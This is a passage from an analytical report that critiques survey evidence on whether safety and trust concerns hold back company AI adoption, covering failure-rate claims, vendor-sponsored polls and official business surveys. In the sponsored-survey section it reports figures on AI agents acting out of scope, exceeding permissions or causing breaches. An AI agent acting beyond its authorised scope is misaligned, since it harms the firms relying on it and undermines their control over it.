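Accounts of the survey usually name cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles companies cited. Because two of these three are safety and trust concerns, the survey supports the popular account more strongly than the other figures do. But these are only stated reasons, and S&P has given security less weight in other statements, though it still usually mentions cost. In November 2024, around the time of the survey, S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) quoted its chief analyst, Eric Hanselman, as saying that data quality and budget limits were the leading causes of AI project failures. In January 2026, S&P Global (2026) described the major concerns as data quality, rising costs and a lack of central control. According to *Why AI Readiness Is an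 Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase*, S&P also found that organisations with above-average failure rates were more likely to report failures of communication and targeting than of the technology itself.

Companies were still adopting AI despite the cancellations. In October, S&P Global (2025) reported that 60% of the survey's respondents said they were implementing generative AI, and analyst Alex Johnston's write-up of the survey for S&P was titled *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*. Rising cancellations and rapid adoption make sense together if companies were starting many more projects. A company that starts ten projects and drops six counts towards the 42%, but it has four systems in use, compared with one at a company that keeps its only project and so isn't counted.

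### Ordinary IT projects

RAND's other claim, that AI projects fail twice as often as IT projects without AI, would mean that around 40% of ordinary IT projects fail. Estimates range from far below to far above that. The best-known survey is the Standish Group's *Chaos Report* from the mid-1990s, in which 365 IT managers classified projects covering 8,380 applications. They reported that 16.2% of projects finished on time, within budget and with every planned feature. Another 52.7% went into operation but were late, over budget or missing features, and companies cancelled 31.1%. The failure rate was 31% if only cancelled projects count as failures, or 84% if the middle group counts too.

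IEEE Spectrum's *Why Software Fails* (2005) used a narrower definition, counting a project as a failure only if the company abandoned it entirely, before or shortly after delivery. The article gave 5% as a conservative failure rate, and its author thought 15% to 20% was realistic for projects of $10 million or more. A study led by Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, measured overspending instead. eWeek reported that IT projects in the study overran by 27% on average, but a few overran by an average of 197%.

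An 80% failure rate for AI projects would be 16 times the rate for ordinary IT projects under one of these definitions and slightly below the ordinary IT rate under another. No one can tell whether AI projects fail twice as often without applying the same definition to both.

Gartner (2026) comes closest to doing so for AI, with a survey of 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025. Of their AI use cases, 28% succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% landed in between. The success and failure rates were both slightly better than in the Standish survey, but the surveys were 30 years apart and asked different questions, so little can be concluded from the difference. MyBusinessFuture presented the Gartner survey as confirming an 80.3% failure rate, but the rate is 72% even if every project that did not fully succeed counts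 as a failure.

The managers who had seen failures mostly told Gartner that they had expected too much, too fast. Skill gaps and poor or scarce data each came up in 38% of answers. Gartner's summary doesn't list fear of harm, security or legal liability among the causes. Failures were most common in systems that repair faults or manage workflows on their own, where managers expected more than the tools could reliably do. This unreliability is a technical limit, but it can also make managers reluctant to let the next agent act unsupervised.

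### Why a company might want a high failure rate

By the time a company cancels a large software project, it may have spent years and millions on something it had promised to deliver. A company runs an AI pilot to find out whether to spend the money. For example, say a company has ten ideas for AI systems that would cost 100 each to build, and two of them would be worth 400 each and the rest nothing. If it builds all ten, it spends 1,000 and gets back 800. If it first pilots each idea for 5, and the pilots reliably show which two are good, it spends 50 on pilots and 200 on building, and still gets back 800. It gains 550, even though 80% of its projects count as failures.

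A company with a lower failure rate may have tried only safe ideas or been unwilling to stop bad ones. In its 2018 press release, the source of the 85%, Gartner advised companies to start small and to expect "at best, lessons" from their first AI projects. Like the versions that Nubank dropped after testing, a pilot stopped early because of wrong answers has served its purpose, but it counts the same in a failure rate as a project that collapsed after two years.

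This defence works only for cheap pilots, and some aren't cheap. Pertama Partners, as reported by Sneider, found that the median abandoned project lasted 11 months and cost $4.2 million, though its methods have had no outside review. Alongside its 2024 forecast, Gartner estimated that various ways of deploying generative AI would cost $5 million to $20 million. Companies can also stop too soon, and RAND advised leaders to commit each team to a specific problem for at least a year. None of the headline rates separates quick, inexpensive stops from slow, costly ones.

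Despite the failures, managers still plan to spend more on AI. In a Gartner survey of 1,303 people at larger companies in early 2026, 85% of the heads of business functions planned to increase their AI spending that year, although only 22% of organisations had scaled AI successfully across several business units or put it first in their plans.

| Figure | Source and type | Base | Definition of failure | Role of safety |
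|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | RAND, 2024, quoting "some estimates" | AI projects, with no sample | None given | Not among RAND's five causes |
| 85% through 2022 | Gartner, 2018, forecast | AI projects | Erroneous outcomes due to bias | Central, but lost in retelling |
| At least 30% by end of 2025 | Gartner, 2024, forecast | Generative AI projects | Abandoned after proof of concept | "Inadequate risk controls" is one of four reasons, unranked |
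| At least 50% by end of 2025 | Gartner, later estimate, method not given | Generative AI projects | Abandoned after proof of concept | Same four reasons; business value ranked first |
| Over 40% by end of 2027 | Gartner, 2025, forecast | AI agent projects | Cancelled | "Inadequate risk controls" is one of three reasons, unranked |
| 42%, up from 17% | S&P, 2025, survey | Companies surveyed (1,006 respondents) | Company abandoned most of its AI initiatives | Privacy and security cited as obstacles, along with cost |
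| 20% | Gartner, 2026, survey | AI use cases in IT infrastructure and operations | Failed outright | Not among the main causes reported |

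## Surveys paid for by companies that sell a remedy

Many of the percentages quoted about companies' distrust of AI come from firms that sell software or advice. The seller pays a pollster to question a few hundred managers, publishes the most striking answers and recommends its own kind of product. Denodo, which sells data management software, did this in April 2026. In *Research Reveals Trust Gap Threatening Agentic AI Adoption*, it reported that 67% of organisations struggle with data security and access controls for AI, and warned of a "critical trust crisis" for AI agents.

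Four other surveys from 2026 have similar headlines. Boomi, which sells software that connects a company's separate systems, hired Forrester's consulting arm and announced that only 34% of organisations trust what their agents do (Boomi, 2026). Jitterbit (2026), a competitor, found that security, governance and privacy risks were the most common bottleneck between pilot and production. Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and AI agents, commissioned a survey from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Mascellino (2026) reported the result under the headline *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. KPMG, which sells audit, tax and advisory services, surveys leaders of large American companies every quarter. In its *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), 92% said that security, privacy or risk concerns would influence their AI strategy.

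| Sponsor | Who answered | Who could take part | What the sponsor published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denodo | 850 executives and business decision-makers | People who sponsor, design or run AI projects at organisations with over 1,000 employees | Press releases and a report to download |
| Boomi | 409 IT and technology managers, director level or above | Apparently organisations moving agents beyond pilots | Press release, with the full paper on request |
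| Jitterbit | 1,501 IT decision-makers in the US, UK and Brazil | People whose business already uses AI | Full report, including the wording of 12 questions |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders | Organisations with 1,000 or more employees that are deploying or evaluating agents | Press release and a report to download |
| KPMG | 204 senior leaders | US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Slides showing the top answers |

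### Who answers

The announcements give respondents' job titles but not where the pollsters found them. Jitterbit calls its respondents "a random assortment", but the counts of 500 Americans, 500 Britons and 501 Brazilians look more like quotas than a random draw. Pollsters usually fill such quotas from opt-in panels, in which Pew found larger errors. Samples of managers have an extra problem, because people paid to complete surveys have a reason to claim the job title the pollster wants, and the pollster often has no simple way to check.

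Screening probably matters more than the panel. The Denodo criteria in the table come from *Building AI Agents That Build Trust* by Sartorio, a vice president at the company. Like Jitterbit and Cequence, Denodo questioned only people at organisations that already had some involvement with AI. Such a sample can't measure deterring barriers, which stop firms from starting, because it leaves out most of the firms they stopped. It will contain plenty of revealed barriers, which firms discover by starting. The sample therefore overstates how common difficulties are among firms in general, and it gives almost no information about how many firms stayed away out of fear.

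The same screening makes failure look rare. Only 2.5% of Jitterbit's respondents reported project failure or a negative return, which Jitterbit contrasts with MIT NANDA's 95% and Gartner's 40%. But these respondents were still using AI, and many had presumably approved the projects they were rating. Boomi's finding that 86% of organisations have moved beyond agent pilots has a similar weakness. The full paper's subtitle describes its respondents as leaders at organisations "scaling agentic pilots to production", so the 86% may mostly reflect whom Forrester invited.

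Respondents' jobs also affect their answers. According to TechInformed, 91% of the people EMA questioned worked in technology functions. Apono, which sells software for controlling access to cloud systems, surveyed only senior cybersecurity professionals, whose job is to notice security risks. Sales directors at those professionals' companies might have cited budget instead.

### How a worry becomes a percentage

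KPMG asked leaders what would influence their AI strategy over the next six months. A company could choose "data security/privacy/risk concerns" whether it had cancelled its agents over a security scare or bought a security product and launched on time. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) also includes separate surveys of 100 leaders in each of three industries. In asset management and private equity, 91% named these concerns and 19% were deploying agents, compared with 92% and 53% in the main survey. The concerns were about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain why the deployment rate was nearly three times as high in the main survey.

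Other pollsters ask only whether people are worried, and somebody who is somewhat worried may have changed nothing. The security company Darktrace found that 92% of security professionals are concerned about the impact of AI agents, as reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which covers 20 countries, reports that nearly three in four respondents are "somewhat or greatly concerned" about data security, privacy and risk.

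Security can rank lower when the question is about deployment. In KPMG's June 2026 survey, leaders named data readiness and access as the biggest challenge in deploying agents (58%), followed by skills in human oversight (43%), the complexity of agent systems, technical skills and understanding of costs. Security was not among the five challenges KPMG published. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q4 2025 Pulse Survey* (2026) ranks cybersecurity as the greatest barrier to achieving AI strategy goals, but complexity as the top barrier to deploying agents (65%).

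Lists of ready-made answers have their own effect. Jitterbit asked which barriers were the "primary bottlenecks" keeping AI projects from moving from pilot to production, and respondents could pick up to three of six:

- security, governance and data privacy risks, 38.5%
- high operating costs, 35.4%
- older systems that are hard to connect, 32.2%
- lack of technical expertise, 30.7%
- difficulty proving the return or defining the task, 30.4%
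- lack of direction from leadership, 30.0%

The percentages add up to 197, so the average respondent ticked about two boxes. If people had ticked two at random, each barrier would have got about 33%. With 1,501 respondents, security's lead is too large to be sampling error, but the answers are not far from what inattentive respondents would give.

A list of barriers also makes it likely that almost everyone will report at least one. If each of six barriers has a one-in-three chance of being ticked, and the ticks are independent, 91% of people will tick at least one. In Jitterbit's survey, 95% did. Tech.co's *82% of Businesses Are Experiencing Barriers To Exploring AI* takes its headline from the same kind of total. The financial technology company Bluevine surveyed 942 owners and financial decision-makers at small American businesses, and 82% reported at least one barrier. The most common,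 data security, was reported by 33%.

Some surveys combine several outcomes in one answer. Apono's survey covered 250 security professionals in December 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK. 24x7's *Cybersecurity Concerns Slow AI Agent Adoption, Report Finds* reported that 98% of them said security and data concerns had already "slowed deployments, added review steps, or reduced the scope" of agent projects. This question is better than most because it is about what happened to projects. But one extra approval step would count as a yes, even if it let the firm launch sooner. The 24x7 article nevertheless opens by saying that nearly all cybersecurity leaders are "actively slowing the adoption" of agents.

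EMA's 65% is also the sum of two figures. According to TechInformed, 29% reported an agent acting out of scope with measurable impact on the organisation, and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught first. A near miss may mean that the safeguards worked. Gravitee, which sells tools for managing APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data), counted even suspected breaches. According to DIGIT, 88% of the companies Gravitee polled had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy breach by an agent in the past year.

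Small changes in wording can greatly affect survey results. Over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no agent that had acted out of scope. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 8% said that agents never exceed their intended permissions. It is easier to say "none that I know of" than "never", though wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap because the two groups of respondents differ.

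### What happens to the results afterwards

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* also reports a share of EMA's respondents as a share of pilots. It says that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned". EMA had asked what happened to *most* of the pilots that did not reach production, and 19% of respondents said paused indefinitely and 12% said formally discontinued or abandoned. A company with 50 pilots, two of which stalled, therefore counts the same as a company whose only two pilots both stalled. Mascellino and SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* both repeated the claim, as 30% of pilots.

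Mascellino also reports that security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of stalls, which would be direct evidence of what slows deployment. But this figure, too, may be a share of respondents rather than of stalled pilots, since 98 of EMA's 202 respondents is 48.5% and the survey's other published percentages fit the same base. If so, about half of respondents named security as a major reason for stalling, perhaps among several reasons.

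Sponsors also choose which results to publish and how to combine them. Denodo said in April that 63% of organisations had significant trouble identifying trustworthy data "or preparing it for consumption". Five months later, it gave a figure of 56% from the same survey for trouble finding trustworthy and relevant data (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). The April figure probably combined two answers. Jitterbit asked a separate question about what prevents end-to-end automation, and about four in ten respondents named security and compliance. It then combined those who chose older systems with those who chose scattered data, reported "nearly two-thirds" for integration problems, and called connectivity "the ultimate barrier". Jitterbit also put the heading "Budget Not a Bottleneck" above a chart in which operating cost ranked second of six.

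Press coverage can also overstate a finding. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey by Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about cyber threats. The survey found that 25% of security teams were using AI agents for defence, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within one to two years, and 20% had no plans. The article's summary for search engines reduces this to only 25% of security teams having "actively deployed AI". But Flashpoint asked about agents used for defence, so the results don't cover the other AI tools those teams use or AI use in the rest of the company. "Reluctant" is also a strong word when 80% of the teams were using, testing or considering agents. Respondents did worry about agents that are "confidently wrong", and about data leaks, audits, regulation and cost, but the article doesn't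 give the sample size or how many respondents had each worry.

### Whether repeated surveys can show change

A survey that exaggerates concern can still show a trend if the pollster repeats it, because the exaggeration should be about the same each time. KPMG's quarterly series is the obvious one to use. According to CIO Dive, the share of companies deploying agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% in the second and over 40% in the third. KPMG then reported 26% for the fourth quarter and described it as "more than double 11% in Q1", which is correct but leaves out the higher figures for the second and third quarters. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) put the share at 54%, and the June survey put it at 53%.

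Large companies are very unlikely to have removed a third of their agents in the autumn and then doubled them over the winter. The two surveys in late 2025 had 130 respondents each. With a sample that size, chance alone can move a result by about eight percentage points in either direction, too little to explain a rise from 26% to 54%. More likely, KPMG changed how it counted or reached different companies. Its 2026 total combined firms that were scaling agents, orchestrating several of them, or developing multi-agent systems, and the 26% may have been a narrower count. KPMG also gave two figures for the scaling group in the same first quarter, 40% in March and 33% in June, when it used a slightly different label.

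The reported barriers also change quickly. In KPMG's figures for early 2026, the share citing risk considerations as an obstacle to showing a return on AI fell from 74% to 58%, while the share citing difficulty in scaling rose from 33% to 65%. Security may have become less of an obstacle within months, but only asking similar companies the same question each time could show that.

### Whether the diagnosis matches the product

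Sponsors usually explain the trust problem as well as measure it, and they tend to attribute it to the lack of something they sell. Salesforce, whose many products include integration tools, surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and found that half of agents work in isolation. It also reported that companies were turning to APIs to connect the agents.

| Sponsor | What it sells | What it says is wrong or needed |
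|---|---|---|
| Denodo | Data management software | Better data architecture |
| Boomi | Integration software | Better integration |
| Jitterbit | Integration software | Better integration |
| Salesforce | Business software, including integration tools | APIs to connect isolated agents |
| Cequence Security | Security for applications, APIs and agents | Enforced limits on what agents can do |
| Apono | Access-control software | Better security before agents spread |
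| KPMG | Audit, tax and advisory services | Varies: cybersecurity, data readiness, cost control |
| Bluevine | Financial services for small firms | Data security, then accuracy |

All six companies that sell a specialised product found a need for it in their surveys. KPMG's survey doesn't help test this pattern, because an advisory firm can sell help with almost any problem. The six surveys are a small, non-random sample, and a match between results and product is easy to find when most of the sellers deal in data, integration or security.

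A survey's findings can match what its sponsor sells without anyone being dishonest. In another of its surveys, on identity controls for AI agents, the Cloud Security Alliance disclosed that its own staff analysed the 285 responses, but that Strata, which sells identity management, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Even a careful questionnaire about identity will produce findings about identity. And the founders of a data company presumably thought that data was the problem before they paid for any survey.

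Boomi's conclusion is weaker than most because its method nearly guarantees it. Forrester ranked the 409 organisations by "operational readiness", a score that covers governance, integration and API management, among other things. Boomi compares the top and bottom quarters and reports that integration is the clearest difference between companies that trust their agents and those that don't. For example, 46% of the top quarter use an integration platform with their agents, against 25% of the bottom quarter. But integration was part of the score, so the top quarter would be expected to do better on it. In the top quarter, 55% had high confidence in their agents' decisions, against 22% in the bottom quarter. This gap is more interesting because trust isn't among the listed parts of the score. Good preparation may have produced that confidence, or optimistic managers may have given favourable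 answers to both sets of questions.

The Denodo and Cequence surveys show how much the explanation can depend on the seller. Denodo found that 67% of organisations struggle with security and access controls for AI, and Cequence found that 67% don't restrict new agents to the access their task requires. Denodo recommends a data layer that enforces the limits, while Cequence recommends checking each action as the agent attempts it. Both remedies could be sensible, but neither survey compares them.

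Sponsors don't seem to have invented the worry itself. Bluevine has no AI security product to sell, and its respondents still put data security first. Jitterbit had a commercial interest in integration coming first on its list of six, but security ranked higher.

The sponsors also agree that the AI models aren't the main problem, which bears on demand for alignment work. Denodo says that the trust gap is not a failure of the models, Boomi credits integration rather than "smarter models", and Jitterbit blames "operational realities" instead of the models' limits. None of the three makes its money by building models. Jitterbit's respondents had little opportunity to blame the models, because its list of six barriers had no option for wrong answers or for agents that exceed their instructions. In Bluevine's survey, by contrast, 31% of respondents named lack of trust in AI's accuracy.

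### What these surveys are good for

Sponsored surveys reach people who are scarce in official surveys. Everyone in KPMG's sample leads a company with at least $1 billion in revenue, and more than a third of those companies take in $10 billion or more. A random sample of a country's businesses would include very few such companies. EMA also asked about details that a statistics office is unlikely to cover, such as whether a company could produce a complete record of what one agent did over the past 30 days. Forty-six per cent could not easily do so.

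These surveys are fairly good evidence that security is a common worry among managers who work with AI, and that some agents at large firms have done things nobody authorised. Results that don't suit the sponsor, such as Jitterbit's ranking of security above integration, deserve somewhat more credit. The percentages can't safely be read as shares of all firms or compared between sponsors, and a respondent who selects a barrier hasn't necessarily had a project cancelled or delayed.

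If 86% of Boomi's respondents had moved beyond pilots and only 34% trusted their agents' actions, then at least 52% had moved beyond pilots without that trust. In EMA's survey, 65% had seen an agent act out of scope, and 77% were either scaling agents across departments or moving prototypes into production, so at least 42% were in both groups. Distrust or a bad experience did not stop these firms from deploying agents, though they might have moved faster without it.

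## What official surveys find when they ask firms why they hold back

Unlike most vendors, government agencies and central banks choose whom to survey from lists of ordinary businesses, so they can ask firms without AI for their reasons. The US Census Bureau, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the European Central Bank (ECB) all did this on a large scale in 2025 and early 2026. In all three surveys, the most common reason was that firms had no use for AI or lacked the skills for it. Worries about data, security and ethics ranked lower, but how much lower depends on which firms had to answer and which reasons were listed.

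### Who answered

The Census Bureau put its AI questions into the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a short questionnaire on matters such as revenue, staffing and prices. It goes to about 1.2 million businesses, a sixth of them at a time. The latest set of AI questions ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10%.

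Between February and May 2025, interviewers for DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) telephoned 38,983 private businesses with at least five employees. They completed 3,500 interviews, a response rate of 9%, and later interviewed 100 of those firms at greater length.

In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analyse questions that the ECB added to its regular survey on firms' access to finance. Each round samples about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. In December 2025, 5,067 firms answered the AI questions, mostly by telephone.

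| | US Census Bureau | DSIT | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that had to give reasons | Those with no plans to use AI in the next six months | All firms, including users | Non-users and light users (4,614 firms) |
| Number of reasons allowed | Any number | Any number | The two main ones |
| Weight in the results | Every firm counts equally | Every firm counts equally | Firms with more employees count for more |

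About nine in ten of the American and British firms did not respond. This would bias the results most if firms took part because they cared about AI, which is unlikely in the American and European surveys because they are mostly about other things. In the UK, test interviews showed that firms without AI thought the survey was irrelevant to them when the introduction mentioned AI, so DSIT's interviewers opened with technology in general instead. Only 7% of the British firms refused outright. For most of the others that did not respond, the interviewers never reached the right person.

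The person who answers may not know why the firm held back. The ECB speaks to general managers, finance directors and chief accountants. When the Census Bureau tested its questions, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know the company's technical plans. They could answer "do not know", but the Bureau asks for reasons only if a firm says it has no plans. In the latest survey, 22% of American firms were unsure. A company halfway through a security review of an AI product might well be among them, and the survey would not record its reason for hesitating.

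### What "not applicable" means

The Census Bureau first asked firms why they had no plans to use AI in the winter of 2023–24, offering ten reasons and "other". *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 80.9% of these firms thought AI was not applicable to their business. Another 7.3% did not know what AI could do, and 6.6% had concerns about privacy or security. Few mentioned cost, skills, data or the law. The paper's examples of businesses that may not yet see a use for AI are barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners.

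Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports answers from two years later for one state, where AI use closely matches the national rate. Among firms with no plans to use AI, about 63% said it was not applicable. About 22% cited privacy or security, and the same share cited a lack of knowledge. Far fewer cited cost (7%) or a shortage of skilled workers (6%). If North Carolina is typical, the share of firms citing privacy or security more than tripled in two years.

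But the U.S. Census Bureau changed the question in November 2025 from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Smith warns against comparing the new figures directly with the old ones.

The change moved some firms out of the group asked why they hold back. A plumber who used a chatbot only to draft emails could truthfully answer no to the old question but has to answer yes to the new one. In 2023–24, about 71% of American firms did not expect to use AI. In the latest survey, 56% did not, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

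A smaller group can't account for the whole jump, though. In 2023–24, the 6.6% who cited privacy or security made up 4.7% of all firms. Even if none of the firms that have since left the group shared this worry, that 4.7% would be only about 8% of the smaller group, far below 22%.

The new wording probably also changed how the remaining firms understood the question. A builder asked about "producing goods or services" may think of laying bricks and answer that AI doesn't apply, but the same builder asked about "any business function" may think of invoices and customer records, where privacy is an obvious objection.

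Canadian data suggest the same thing. Statistics Canada (2025) asked firms a similar question in the third quarter of 2025, a few months before the American survey. One of the listed reasons was that AI was not relevant to the goods or services the firm provides, and 78.1% of the firms without plans to use AI chose it. Only 8.1% cited privacy and security. Those results are close to the American ones from two years earlier, when the American question also mentioned goods or services. Canadian firms may worry less, and American firms may have become more worried as they learned more about AI. But because the wording of the American question changed, the Census data can't show how much of the increase is real.

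Firms may also choose "not applicable" for different reasons. Some probably have no use for AI, while others have never looked. Bonney and colleagues suspect that some chose it because they didn't know what AI could do. One British shop manager told DSIT that it was hard to visualise "what a real application of AI in a shop would be". A firm at that stage is not yet worrying about data leaks, and a safer model would not change its answer. Several of the British firms with no plans to use AI wanted to see it working in a business like their own first.

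A manager's answer doesn't always describe what the staff do. In the latest American survey, 17.9% of firms said they used AI in a business function, but 22.6% said their employees used it for work. So some of the firms that call AI inapplicable may have employees who use it every week.

Privacy ranks much higher among firms that have considered using AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees why they decided against AI after considering it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives the EU results for 2025. Lack of expertise was the most common reason at 70.3%, followed by unclear legal consequences at 53.6% and concerns about data protection and privacy at 52.7%. The privacy figure rose from 48.8% a year earlier, while the expertise figure hardly changed.

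| Survey | Firms that gave reasons | Cited data protection, privacy or security |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2023–24 | Not expecting to use AI to produce goods or services | 6.6% |
| Canada, 2025 | Not planning to use AI within 12 months | 8.1% |
| North Carolina, 2025–26 | Not planning to use AI in any business function | About 22% |
| EU, 2025 | Considered AI and decided against it | 52.7% |

The Eurostat figures are the strongest official support for the claim that safety and trust concerns keep firms from using AI. Over half of the firms that considered AI and decided against it named one of these concerns, although most of them also lacked expertise. Reports often omit that these figures cover only firms that had considered AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) describes the same three barriers as the main ones "among European businesses", which would include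 all the firms that never considered AI.

### Common barriers and serious ones

DSIT tried to measure both how common each barrier to AI adoption was and how much it mattered, because the most common barriers may not be the most significant. Its interviewers asked all 3,500 firms which factors prevented them from adopting AI, or had done so in the past, and then how significant each of those factors was. The last column below is the product of the two results, an estimate of the share of all firms that faced the barrier and thought it significant.

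| Barrier | Firms that named it | Share of those firms that called it significant | Estimated share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use identified | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Too complex to integrate or scale | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
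| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |
| Complex or missing data | 21% | 70% | 15% |
| Dependence on one vendor | 7% | 60% | 4% |

Ethical concerns have the highest score for significance, and DSIT calls them the most significant barrier in its summary, "with 8 in 10 citing this". That means 80% of the 22% of firms that had such concerns, though a reader could easily take it to mean 80% of all British firms. Across all firms, ethical concerns are a serious barrier about as often as cost, and much less often than having no use for AI.

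The high score fits how people answer such lists. Nearly any small firm can agree that it has limited AI skills, even if nobody there has ever wanted to use AI, while a manager who brings up ethics has usually thought about it. So the 80% is good evidence that these firms' ethical concerns are sincere, but it doesn't show that ethics holds back more firms than a lack of skills does.

A barrier that firms called "significant" also wasn't necessarily decisive. Firms could call several barriers significant, and DSIT included firms that already used AI in the question. AI users made up 16% of firms, but only 2% of firms were users that had faced no barriers. So most users named something that had "prevented" them from adopting AI, and later adopted it anyway.

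Firms' ethical concerns were mainly about jobs, bias and decision-making. One small construction firm did not know what AI could do for it "without losing one of us doing it". A retailer wondered whether AI might be biased in hiring. Alignment work might reduce such bias, but it would not ease the construction firm's worry about jobs.

DSIT's list had no entry for data security or wrong answers, though in the longer conversations firms named both among the most common challenges in deploying AI safely. Some of this worry probably went into the answers about unclear regulation. One architecture practice, for example, asked who would be liable if an AI tool introduced a mistake into a building's design. But the 22% for ethical concerns leaves out much of what this report calls safety and trust concerns, so it isn't their total.

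The ECB's list comes closer. Firms that used AI only lightly or not at all had to give their two main reasons, which should filter out barriers that managers would mention only in passing:

- lack of AI skills, 25%
- concerns about data, privacy or ethics, 19%
- incompatibility with existing systems, 19%
- AI is not useful for the firm, 16%
- distrust of AI-based results, 13%
- costs exceed the expected benefits, 9%

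Ferrando and colleagues describe these as percentages of firms, but they add up to 101%, when they would add up to about 200% if every firm had given two reasons. Either most firms gave only one reason, or the figures are percentages of answers. If they are percentages of answers and every firm gave two, about 38% of firms named data, privacy or ethics and 26% named distrust of results, so between 38% and 64% had at least one of these concerns, depending on how many named both. If the figures are percentages of firms, 19% to 32% of firms had at least one.

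On either reading, safety and trust concerns rank higher in the ECB survey than in the American or British ones. The surveys differ in which firms answered as well as in what they asked. Of the 4,614 firms that gave reasons in the ECB survey, 2,914 already used AI to some extent, so many of the answers describe obstacles that firms met after they had started. The Census Bureau would have classed an American firm at that stage as a user and would not have asked it for reasons.

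### Whether concerns delayed deployment

None of these percentages shows whether a worry cost a firm any time. DSIT's 100 longer conversations, held between March and May 2025, come closest, because the firms discussed whether concerns about reliability, trust or safety had affected their decisions to deploy AI. Most said that their concerns had not prevented or delayed deployment. DSIT lists the exceptions:

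- Media reports of hacking or unreliable AI had put some firms off.
- One firm was less keen to deploy AI because a client had security concerns.
- One firm had looked into a new AI technology, found it too unreliable to justify the cost, and put off its decision to see whether reliability would improve.
- A transport and storage firm had tried cameras on its trucks that were meant to detect moving objects and people. The cameras were unreliable, and the firm did not install any more.

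The last two firms did slow down, but mostly because the products did not work well enough. The one that put off its decision was waiting for better information, as Hall and Khan describe. Both might have bought if the product had been more reliable. Only the firms that read about hacking fit the popular account well, since they worried before they had any experience of their own.

This is the most direct official evidence on delay, and it counts against the view that safety and trust concerns slow deployment, but it has several weaknesses. DSIT does not say how many firms "most" refers to. The firms had all agreed to a second conversation, and 59 of the 100 had fewer than 50 employees. Some had no plans to use AI, and a firm that sees no use for a technology can truthfully say that its concerns have not delayed it. DSIT also reports that worries about client and customer data had prevented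 some firms from deploying AI, which is hard to reconcile with such a short list of exceptions. Firms that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it than firms that did, and DSIT thinks this was often because they did not understand how it would work in their business.

The firms were also talking about fairly simple tools. Of the British firms that used AI, 85% used it to process or generate text, usually through ready-made products they had bought, and most had somebody check the results. A person who spots a wrong date in a draft email can correct it, so these firms had little reason to hold back. Only 7% of users had AI agents, and few people in the longer conversations had heard of them. Among firms that used or planned to use each technology, 32% faced significant barriers with agents, compared with 18% for text tools. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found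 that 41% of firms that handle digitised data used AI in 2025–26, so the 2025 answers may no longer describe British firms very well.

DSIT also asked firms using AI how long they had considered it before deployment. To the nearest year, 71% said one year and 11% said two. Since one year is the shortest answer in the results, it presumably includes firms that took only a few months. Long delays therefore seem to have been rare among firms that went ahead. But these figures leave out firms still undecided after three years, and worries would be most likely to show up among those firms.

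### Why averages say little about large companies

According to TechInformed, Federal Reserve tables show that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workers. The Census results give each of these firms the same weight as a small business. In 2023–24, the firms that did not expect to use AI had 18 employees on average. If every firm with 250 or more employees had dropped its AI plans over security, the share citing security among firms without AI plans would have risen by less than two percentage points, even though those decisions would have affected more than half of the workforce.

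DSIT's results have the same limitation. It deliberately interviewed many large firms, 318 in all, so that it could report on them separately. But its overall results weight each group by its real share of British businesses, so the 318 count as only 62 of the 3,500 firms, while firms with fewer than 50 employees count as 3,194. DSIT's finding that 71% of firms had found no use for AI therefore mainly describes small firms.

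The ECB finds some use of AI at about 70% of firms, while DSIT finds 16%. The gap arises partly because the ECB gives more weight to bigger employers, counts pilots and very infrequent use, and surveyed firms later in the year.

In the ECB survey, 23% of firms with 250 or more employees named data, privacy or ethics as a reason for holding back, compared with 16% of smaller firms. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this is because large firms face more regulation and public scrutiny. But part of the gap may arise because only 8% of large firms said AI was not useful to them, against 20% of smaller firms. If the figures are percentages of answers, they add up to 100%, so when fewer firms choose "not useful", the combined share of the other reasons must rise. Leaving that reason out, data, privacy or ethics accounts for 25% of the remaining answers from large firms and 20% from smaller ones.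 Large firms still seem more concerned, but by about five percentage points instead of seven.

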